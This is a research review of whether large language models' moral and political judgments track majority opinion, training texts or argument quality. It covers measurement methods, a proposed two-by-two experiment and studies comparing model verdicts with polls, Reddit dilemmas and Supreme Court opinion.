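# Whether language models' moral judgments follow majority opinion or argument quality

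## What would show that a model follows the majority, or the argument?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, moral and political questions, such as whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life or whether a state may close churches during an epidemic. The answers often match what most people think. A model may be repeating majority opinion, or it may be responding to reasons that also persuade most people. The difference matters most when the majority is wrong, because a model that responds to reasons has some chance of catching the mistake, while one that repeats majority opinion will repeat it.

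### How a model comes to give moral verdicts

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. Nobody labels anything right or wrong at this stage, but the model still absorbs moral opinions because the texts are full of them. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, lists human values and biases among the regularities a model learns during pretraining, along with grammar and facts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven models before and after their later training. After pretraining alone, the models' internal activity already separated moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and the later training changed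 only parts of that structure.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, may follow the question "Is euthanasia wrong?" with a second exam question or an angry forum reply. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers first fine-tune it on example questions with good responses. In the next stage, preference optimization, human raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. In one common version, a separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model learns to score well with it, subject to a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers also have the model criticize and revise its own drafts according to written principles. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed several models through post-training and found that fine-tuning largely determined their political stances.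 Preference optimization rarely changed those stances, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets expressed nearly the same values.

A single answer is a poor guide to a model's judgment on a question, because the same model can answer differently on the next try. Bhatia and colleagues took five answers to each question, had another model classify each as supporting, neutral or opposing, and averaged over fifty questions per topic. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data*, collected thirty answers per question, five to each of six wordings. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used a finer method that doesn't require sampling. They asked models to place moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7 and read off the probability that the model assigned to each digit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model whose provider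 hides those probabilities, they drew twenty answers instead.

Verdicts measured in these ways can still change when a dilemma is reworded or its options are reordered. When Wang and Koch reworded their dilemmas twice, the most probable answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50 to 75% of cases, though the ranking of the dilemmas changed little. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a small version of Google's Gemma 4 reversed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios when they swapped the order of the options. To attribute a change of verdict to an argument, an experimenter therefore needs a control in which the model answers again without the argument.

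A model's moral verdict also doesn't show how it would act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) treats what a model judges right and what it does as separate measurements. The paper warns that a difference between models before and after post-training may come from the test format, because a base model can only complete plain text, and that format gives misleading results for chat models.

### Three majorities

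"The majority" could mean any of three groups of people. The most obvious is the population that pollsters survey, but the majority view can change depending on which people they ask. Xu and colleagues used a survey on US Supreme Court decisions, including one that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of all respondents, 53.6% agreed with that decision, compared with 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. A model that agrees with the Court therefore matches the majority of all respondents but disagrees with most Democrats.

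The majority view in the training texts can differ from the public's, because some people write a great deal online while most write little, and a view can remain common in archives long after the public has dropped it. To estimate the majority view in the texts, Xu and colleagues searched public training corpora by keyword (a search for a lethal injection case found 206 documents in one corpus) and had a model score each document for its support of the Court's decision. The scores were rough, correlating at 0.68 with human labels on a sample of 80 documents, but they suggest that most of the models tested were closer to the texts than to the polls.

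The third group is the people who rate a model's answers, who can be few and similar to one another. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) examined Delphi, a model trained directly on people's moral judgments. Three crowd-workers checked each output, and a majority vote decided whether it was acceptable. The annotators of the underlying datasets, where their demographics were recorded, were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States. Talat and colleagues concluded that such a model could at best mimic the population behind its data. They also objected to averaging itself, because people form their ethics through debate and dissent from accepted norms, which an average leaves out.

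Nobody knows in advance which of the three groups, if any, a general-purpose model resembles. A model that disagrees with the polls may look independent while repeating the views in its training texts. Researchers therefore have to specify which majority they are testing against.

### Why agreement with the public settles nothing

Suppose a poll finds that nine people in ten think it wrong to cheat a friend out of money, and a model gives the same verdict. A model that copies opinion would do that. So would a model that weighs the harm to the friend. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point exact:

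odds after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict | follows arguments) / P(verdict | follows majority)

If a verdict has probability 0.95 under both hypotheses, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand such questions. But suppose the better argument supports the unpopular side, and an argument-following model would take that side with probability 0.8 and a majority-following one with probability 0.1. A single verdict for that side then multiplies the odds in favor of argument-following by eight.

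Such questions are hard to find because majority opinion tends to favor the side with the better arguments. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States and Greece how well arguments from harm, fairness and liberty applied to each side of 33 moral issues. In surveys from 94 societies, opinion had generally moved toward the side those arguments favored, with a correlation of 0.63. The arguments favored acceptance of homosexuality more strongly than any other position, and the odds that a person accepts it rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade.

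The study recorded which arguments people think apply, which doesn't show that those arguments are good. It also predicted the direction in which opinion would change, so a view can have the better arguments and still be in the minority today. Questions where this happens are useful tests. Equal rights for legal immigrants is another candidate, because harm, fairness and liberty arguments strongly favor them, yet public support fell.

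A model can learn to argue better without judging better, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that the justification produced the verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their small Gemma model by rewarding it for the arguments it rated highest in head-to-head comparisons. The model became more decisive, but it still sided with whoever told the story, whichever party that was, almost as often (45.3% of cases before training, 44.0% after). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Changing the argument and checking whether the verdict changes with it takes more work than asking a model for its reasons, but it gives better evidence.

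### A two-by-two test

The experiment varies the quality of an argument and the popularity of its conclusion separately. The researcher picks moral questions with known poll results, then writes a strong and a weak argument for a popular conclusion and does the same for an unpopular one. For example, most people accept eating meat. A strong argument against it might start from the suffering of farmed animals and the small benefit to the diner, while a weak one might point out that a famous actor has given it up. The researcher asks the model for a verdict, then gives it one argument in a fresh conversation and asks for a verdict again in the same format. The stance shift is how far the verdict moves toward the argument's conclusion, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

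The table shows what four imaginary models would do. All the numbers are invented.

| Argument and conclusion | Follows arguments | Follows the majority | Yields to anything | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, popular | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Strong, unpopular | 40 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Weak, popular | 5 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Weak, unpopular | 5 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Quality effect | 35 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
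| Popularity effect | 0 | 35 | 0 | 22.5 |

The top row does little to distinguish the models, because a strong argument for a popular conclusion moves all of them by 40 points or more. The middle two rows separate a model that follows arguments from one that follows the majority. The model that follows arguments moves for a strong argument against common opinion but not for a weak argument in its favor, and the model that follows the majority does the reverse. A large shift is not evidence of open-mindedness, since the model that yields to anything moves 40 points whether the argument is good or bad.

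Real models will probably look more like the last column, and there the two effects need calculating. The quality effect is the average shift for strong arguments minus the average shift for weak ones:

(45 + 20)/2 − (25 + 5)/2 = 32.5 − 15 = 17.5

The popularity effect is the average shift toward popular conclusions minus the average shift toward unpopular ones:

(45 + 25)/2 − (20 + 5)/2 = 35 − 12.5 = 22.5

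So this model responds to both popularity and argument quality, and somewhat more to popularity. Argument quality has a slightly larger effect when the conclusion is popular (45 − 25 = 20 points) than when it is not (20 − 5 = 15). This is not necessarily a defect, since a person unsure about a question may sensibly treat wide agreement as evidence.

The researcher also has to report results question by question, because averages can mislead. A model that follows arguments on half the questions and the majority on the other half would have four averages of 40, 22.5, 22.5 and 5, which gives 17.5 for both effects. From these averages, it would look like a model that always weighs the two together.

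The model's starting position is a more serious problem. Wang and Koch found that the models they tested move readily toward views close to their own and much less toward distant ones. When an argument supported a position one or two steps away on the seven-point scale, models closed 30 to 50% of the gap. At four steps or more, they closed 7 to 24%. Ratings of the arguments' persuasiveness and clarity explained little of the difference. If a model already leans toward the majority, unpopular conclusions start farther away, and it will move a smaller share of the way toward them for that reason alone. The experimenter would then report an effect of popularity that may only be an effect of distance. The scale can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that already agrees with a popular conclusion at 85 points out of 100 can move only 15 more. To avoid these distortions,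 experimenters can choose questions on which the model starts near the middle, or match starting distances across the four cells.

The arguments should also be similar in length and polish. Experimenters should not tell the model which conclusion is popular, so that any knowledge of its popularity comes from training. Announcing that most people agree, or letting the user take a side, would test conformity or sycophancy, which need separate experiments.

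### What makes an argument good

The test is only as good as its labels "strong" and "weak". In philosophy, an argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. *Soundness and Cogency* (Gibbons and Kingsbury, 2024) defines a sound argument as a valid one with true premises. Many respectable arguments are not valid, because their premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Textbooks call these arguments strong, and cogent if their premises are also true. This sense of "strong" is narrower than the one the test uses.

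The philosophy handout *Argument Analysis* gives a moral example: humans eating meat is part of the order of nature, and whatever is part of the order of nature is morally acceptable, so eating meat is morally acceptable. The argument is valid, but whether it succeeds depends on the second premise, which would also make many other natural behaviors morally acceptable.

Soundness is too strict a standard for the two-by-two test. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so two sound arguments cannot support opposite sides of one question. A researcher who required soundness would have to take the popular and unpopular conclusions from different questions, and could not then separate the effect of popularity from the effect of the topic. The test needs a quality that comes in degrees and that arguments on both sides can have.

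The usual scheme for rating argument quality comes from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which drew it from older theories and applied it to 320 arguments. It has fifteen dimensions, one for overall quality and fourteen under three headings, which *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. Logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. This use of "cogency" is looser than the textbook one, since premises need only be worthy of belief. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is the power to persuade an audience, and includes the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language and good order. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps settle a disagreement,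 including whether it answers objections that anyone could foresee.

Two of these dimensions depend partly on popularity. As De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues phrase them for an automated judge, one is whether the argument persuades its target audience and the other is whether the audience would accept it. An argument for an unpopular conclusion will therefore lose marks on both. The two-by-two test should instead define "strong" by the logical dimension and the handling of objections, and keep the rhetoric equal across arguments.

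### Judging soundness without taking a vote

That repair is only partial, because scoring the logical dimension still requires someone to judge whether the premises deserve belief, and for moral premises that is often a crowd. One large dataset of argument quality, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used to check their judge, scores each argument by what is in effect a poll, the weighted share of people who rated it favorably. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) holds that raters with different backgrounds, experiences and values will inevitably disagree about which arguments are good, to some extent even about logical form. If raters score an argument higher because its premises are familiar, the "strong" cells fill with popular premises. A model that merely echoes opinion will then change its judgments more in response to strong arguments than to weak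 ones, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it follows reasons.

Logic can settle part of the problem without asking what most people think. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and encoded each as a situation with two duties. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, confirmed in 156 of 185 cases that a person could fulfill either duty but not both. The same kind of tool can sort valid arguments from invalid ones. A researcher could then give a model two arguments with the same conclusion and almost the same premises, one of which contains an invalid step. Popularity could explain little of any difference in how the model judged them.

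Validity is a weak measure of an argument's quality because it is easy to achieve. The argument from the order of nature, for example, is valid. A solver also checks only the encoding it is given, and the encoding in this study could not express that one duty outweighs another, which is what many moral disputes are about.

Another approach is to ask the model about possible premises one at a time, keep those it endorses, and use them to argue for a conclusion it rejects. Other people's opinions of the premises don't matter. This resembles reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Brophy gives an example from Rawls in which the initially plausible principle that the majority's will is just has to give way when it conflicts with the conviction that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience.

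The example also shows a weakness of the approach. An argument can show that a set of beliefs conflicts without showing which belief to drop. A model that abandons the premise has responded to the argument as much as one that accepts the conclusion, but it scores a stance shift of zero, so the researcher should ask about the premises again afterwards. The premises may also be majority opinion that the model absorbed in training. Critics of reflective equilibrium, including R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, objected that it may only make existing prejudices consistent. The method measures consistency, which is worth having but does not guarantee that the beliefs are sound.

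Experts could grade the arguments instead, but they do not agree very well. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that when three experts who had helped create the original scoring scheme graded posts from debate websites, their agreement was 0.51 for overall quality and 0.26 for emotional appeal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the people who wrote the definitions agree only that far, one expert's label of "strong" is unreliable, and averaging several experts' grades replaces a large consensus with a small one. The small consensus may still be better if the experts can give high grades to arguments for conclusions they reject. Researchers can check that by asking for the experts' own opinions alongside their grades.

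Replacing human raters with an automated judge does not remove the influence of majority opinion. The larger judge that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Where the crowd's preference was strongest, the judge sided with the crowd on 95% of the pairs for which it gave a steady preference. This agreement is useful if the judge is meant to imitate human raters, but it makes the judge a poor choice when the test needs one that is independent of them.

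On some moral questions, most notably slavery, most people once held a view that almost nobody now defends. Arguments against slavery circulated while it still had wide support, and few people today would dispute a researcher who marked them as good. But that agreement is itself a consensus, formed later, and consensus changes. Within the few decades that Strimling and colleagues studied, acceptance of divorce and euthanasia rose while acceptance of adultery fell. People can also argue badly for a right conclusion, as some abolitionist pamphlets surely did. Current models are also trained on texts written after opinion turned, so the once unpopular conclusion is now the popular one. Testing it as an unpopular conclusion would require a model trained only on texts from before that change.

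## How closely do models' moral and political judgments match public opinion?

Models usually agree with the majority on questions where most people agree. They match public opinion much less closely on questions that divide people, because a model tends to give the same answer nearly every time. The measured match therefore depends on whether researchers compare only the most common answer or the whole distribution of answers. A match across the whole distribution is called distributional alignment.

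### How to measure the gap

Suppose 60% of people think it acceptable to miss a cousin's wedding for a job interview, and 40% think it isn't. A researcher puts the question to a model a hundred times, and it answers "acceptable" 95 times. The model has matched the majority verdict, but its share of "acceptable" answers is 35 points too high:

|0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35

This absolute difference can rank models in the opposite order from a count of matching verdicts. A second model that answered "acceptable" 45 times would get the majority verdict wrong but miss the distribution by only 15 points.

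Many poll questions offer more than two answers, in an order that matters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give an example in which every person answers "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Compared option by option, both miss completely, although the first is plainly closer. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, corrects for this. It treats the answers as piles of earth along a line and finds the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of steps. Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1 and average it over all questions:

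alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

With four options, the largest possible distance is three steps. The model that answers "fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, and the model that answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

Scores on this scale make models look closer to public opinion than they are, because even a model that always gives the same answer can score above 0.7. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options and a model always picks the second, the distance is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and the alignment is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. With two options, the Wasserstein distance equals the absolute difference between the model's and the public's shares for either option.

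### Everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on the kind of personal conflict that users bring to chatbots. It uses posts and replies from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The dataset contains 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024.

The researchers rewrote the posts because models train on Reddit and might have memorized the forum's verdicts, and because models tend to side with the narrator. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post without the forum's style, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the same model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when more than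 90% of them backed the narrator, but far worse when more than 90% condemned the narrator. On the retellings, the match was about equally close in both cases.

Each of ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The models' share of "acceptable" judgments differed from the human share by an average of 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling all the models' answers reduced this gap to 0.22. Having a model answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not improve on the plain GPT models. Models agreed closely with commenters on dilemmas where commenters were nearly unanimous, but the gap for the GPT models rose to 0.34 where commenters split about evenly.

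The average gap of 0.25 is hard to interpret by itself, because very different models could produce it. The study has about equally many dilemmas at each level of agreement, from an even split to unanimity, so a model that always gave the majority verdict would average about 0.25, and so would a model that flipped a coin every time. The majority-follower would miss by about 45 points on the most divided fifth of the dilemmas and 5 points on the most one-sided fifth, while the coin-flipper would miss by about 5 points and 45 points. The GPT models resemble the majority-follower, but not perfectly. A model that never varied its verdict on a dilemma would miss by at least 40 points throughout the most divided fifth. The GPT models missed by 34, so they must have given mixed answers to some of those dilemmas.

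The models often settled on one verdict even for evenly split dilemmas, which have hardly any majority to follow. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) noted in the study's preprint that this verdict was usually "acceptable". This could reflect leniency, or it could come from the test format, since the study's published prompts list "acceptable" before "unacceptable".

People and models also gave a reason with each verdict, and the researchers sorted the values in those reasons into 60 types. The ten values models cited most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values were in both top tens, so models appeal to the same popular values as people, but they rarely cite the less common ones. Some of this difference is expected, because 32 different people will think of more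 considerations than one respondent asked 32 times.

The narrow range seems to be a default that instructions can change. When Russo and colleagues gave models varying sets of value weights, based on how often people cite each value on a topic, the average gap between model and human judgments fell from 22 points to 8. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 to 11. A model that usually gives the majority verdict can therefore reach the minority one when told to weigh other values. The reported drop on the most divided dilemmas, from 31 points to 5, looks too large, because with about 32 answers per dilemma, chance alone should leave even a perfectly matched model about 7 points off.

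Reddit users may differ from the general population. The commenters chose to judge strangers in public, they wrote in English, and most of them probably live in Western countries. Since models train on Reddit, the forum's majority view may be closer to the majority view in training text than to the one a poll would find. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact gaps may not hold for current ones.

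### Same verdicts, different reasons

Two judges can condemn the same act for different reasons, and counting matching verdicts won't show the difference. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues compared verdicts and reasons separately in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (August 2026). They chose 500 short items from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, with 100 each on everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and seven models judged the same items under the same instructions. For everyday wrongs, duties and justice, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. The list for everyday wrongs had ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

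Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3 to 88.9% of the items. Pairs of annotators agreed about as often (88.1%), and pairs of these models agreed somewhat more often (91.2%).

To compare reasons, the researchers divided the number of principles that both judges chose by the number that at least one chose. If a person picks harm and honesty and a model picks harm and respect, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33.

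| Average overlap in chosen principles | Everyday wrongs | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Between annotators | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Between annotators and models | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| Between the three leading models | 0.687 | 0.478 |

Models share fewer reasons with the annotators than the annotators share with one another, but the gap is modest because people's reasons overlap so little. The middle row includes four smaller open models as well as the three leading ones. The high overlap among the leading models is more striking, because three companies trained them separately and they still explain their verdicts more alike than people from one region do.

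The items on duties show a larger difference. In one, a person asked about paying cash at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across these items, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Annotators also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle on these items, but models cited it much less often.

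Machidon and colleagues treat the stated reasons as part of a model's output, not as the cause of its answer. Different reasons matter most when they lead to different verdicts in new cases. In one item, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation because he sold him a nice truck. All three people who annotated this item found the claim reasonable, but all three leading models did not. The study had five annotators in total, all of broadly Central European background, and the researchers picked the items for their moral content, so the percentages may not carry over to other people or questions.

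### Opinion polls

Researchers began giving models large opinion polls in 2023, using systems that are now obsolete. Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They measured the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer, and compared the results with the responses of the whole US sample and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

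OpenAI's post-trained models matched the public less well than its base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates, so it would have scored as highly representative of Democrats if only top answers were compared. But its answers showed almost none of the disagreement among Democrats. The models also did not match the same group best on every topic. Even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

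*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one Anthropic model using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares answers option by option and ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages.

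One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model's figure was about 40 points below the American one, and its preferred answer would have put it in a small minority in Russia.

### Whom should a driverless car spare?

The longest series of comparisons uses the Moral Machine, an experiment that gathered 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of lives, age, social status, and whether those at risk are people or pets. For each factor, researchers calculate how much it changes the chance of being spared. They then measure the mismatch between a model and people around the world as the straight-line distance between their two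 sets of nine numbers.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, found that models such as GPT-4 broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but the models held these preferences more rigidly than people, who only leaned toward them. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested 52 models and found that larger open models made judgments closer to people's. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models put too much weight on particular principles.

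By 2026 there were enough models to estimate the effect of size. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The distance from people's preferences fell as size grew:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79. At that rate, halving the distance would require a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and this difference was largest among smaller models. Release date made no difference after controlling for size, though nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and the sizes of the commercial ones are estimates.

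Takemoto interprets the trend as a growing ability to make moral judgments. But the distance measures only agreement with an average, and a model could also reach that agreement by copying people's preferences. The measure also penalizes some principled disagreement. If people on average favor pedestrians of higher social status, a model that ignores status counts as farther from human judgment, even though many people would defend its choice.

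### Predicting an opinion and holding it

A model's own answer to a moral question often differs from its prediction of how other people would answer. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and put most of the rest on "depends on the situation". When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9% and "morally acceptable" got 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable". The model's prediction was badly wrong, and closer to a stereotype of Russians than to the survey results.

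Much of the interest in prediction comes from pollsters, who face rising costs and falling response rates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), for example, compares models' estimates of how favorably voters saw the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election with exit polls. The accuracy of a prediction depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested two methods on GPT-4o-mini, using 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. In one, the model played an individual from a given group, such as a conservative white woman, twenty times. In the other, it estimated the percentages for the whole group at once. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77.3% of 1,680 comparisons. The simulated individuals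 agreed with one another far more than real people did.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) distinguishes a model's knowledge distribution, the percentages it writes down when asked how a group would answer, from its behavior distribution, the probabilities it assigns to the options when it has to pick one. The paper compares the two for three open models, using World Values Survey results for 66 countries and regions. When the models had to answer as a typical respondent from a given country, their written percentages scored 0.843 to 0.875 on the alignment measure, and their choices scored 0.765 to 0.804. Nearly all of the written percentages' advantage came from a more realistic spread of answers, since the most likely answers were about equally accurate under both methods.

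The two methods nevertheless produced different top answers on 37% of the questions. On those questions, a researcher who relied on the written percentages would credit the model with an answer it would not usually give. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions to reduce this mismatch. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture agreed with the model's most likely choice in 95.6% of cases, against 71.6% for the written percentages. However, the distance from human opinion rose from 28.8 to 33.8 points.

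The two distributions disagreed about as often when the prompt named no country. In that version, the written percentages estimate how people in general would answer, and the choice is closer to the model's own answer. So on nearly four in ten questions, these models did not choose the answer they had estimated to be most common. This is weak evidence against the idea that a model estimates what most people think and repeats it. The prompt still asked the model to "simulate" an answer, and a model can absorb an opinion from its training texts without ever estimating how common it is.

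Liu and colleagues also found that a model can score highly by coincidence. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 countries and regions in how closely its answers matched the written percentages of OLMo 3.1, a model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers and the model's percentages both happened to be spread almost evenly over the options. With the mixed distribution, Mongolia fell to tenth.

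### Do survey answers measure a stable view?

Critics of this research object that a model's survey answers depend too much on how researchers ask. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and varied the procedure. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning and Libovický sampled many answers, its average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022, within the range that separates Western countries from one another. The difference rose to 0.188 when the model still explained its reasoning but always produced its most probable next word. For comparison, the difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069. A researcher could therefore report that the model resembles Americans closely or hardly at all, depending on how it generated its answers, which many studies don't report.

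A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how people's beliefs go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers was correlated, both among people and across repeated runs of a model. On this measure, the Mistral setup with the best average match differed from Americans by 1.62, while the human populations in the study differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were roughly right on average but did not combine into the sets of views that real people hold. All four models tested were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so larger models may do better.

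Yes-or-no wording can also bias the answers of recent models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials. Someone who approves of an action should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to say no to both. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, its bias was 0.91, of which 0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and 0.21 from a preference for whichever option came last. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias when Huang reversed the question in this way, which is the usual precaution. But when he replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model favored whichever answer affirmed the question, with a strength of 0.42.

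Forcing a choice between two options can also make models and people appear to disagree when both would prefer a compromise. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two alternatives to each dilemma, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. Exact agreement between models and people was modest. But when a person chose one of the added alternatives, models usually did too. When a person chose one of the original options, models did so much less reliably. Most of the agreement on the added alternatives was on the compromise.

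The reply to this objection is that the instability often comes from the answer format, and the models' underlying views are steadier. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 versions that differed in wording, range and direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's position on a dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, far less than the largest yes-or-no biases. In a further test, the models wrote their decisions in their own words, and another model judged which side they had taken. Two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and the results correlated strongly with the numerical ratings (0.87 for the median model).

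So a poor match on a yes-or-no survey may reflect the survey more than the model, and researchers can check by also asking for ratings or free text. Huang's evidence comes from well-known dilemmas about sacrificing lives, redistribution and assisted dying, and answers on taxes or immigration may be less steady. Steady answers may also not come from reasoning, since a model that had memorized the majority view could repeat it just as reliably in all 24 versions.

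## Do a model's opinions come from the public, from its training texts or from its developers?

Models' political opinions follow their training texts more closely than they follow opinion polls. Developers also shape those opinions, largely by choosing the texts, and the small datasets they use in post-training can have a large effect. It is less clear whether models copy the most common view in the texts or learn the reasons given for it.

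### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues' study of Supreme Court decisions makes the most direct comparison between the public, training texts and models. It covers 32 cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rules and gun control. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had given their view of each case. The study represents public opinion as a list of 32 percentages, the share who agreed with each decision, with separate lists for Democrats and Republicans.

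The list for each corpus comes from the keyword search and stance scores described earlier. After excluding documents too long for a model to read, the researchers had between 57 and 2,005 documents per case to score in Dolma, the corpus used to train the OLMo models. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored them from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the average into a probability of support.

Public opinion and training texts can differ sharply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court upheld execution by lethal injection, and 78.8% of survey respondents agreed. Documents in Dolma, a training corpus, averaged 2.25 on a scale where 3 is neutral and lower scores mean opposition to the decision.

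Eight post-trained models then answered each question thirty times, which gave a list of 32 percentages for each model. The researchers compared lists using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no such relationship. The two OLMo models correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in each model's answers that the corpus accounts for, about 40% and 32%. Most of the models' answers did not correlate significantly with the public's.

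The study found that models were not reliably more supportive of the decisions that the public liked more. The models could still have sided with the majority on most decisions. Suppose 55, 60 and 65% of the public support three decisions, and a model supports them in 95, 90 and 85% of its answers. The model sides with the majority on all three, but the correlation between its support and the public's is −1.

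Only the OLMo models were trained on exactly the corpus the researchers searched. For the others, the researchers used similar public corpora or had no matching corpus. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data, but GPT-4o's answers correlated more strongly with Dolma and two other public corpora than with the survey groups. Those three corpora have similar leanings, so the result suggests that models reflect web text in general but can't show that each model reflects its own training corpus.

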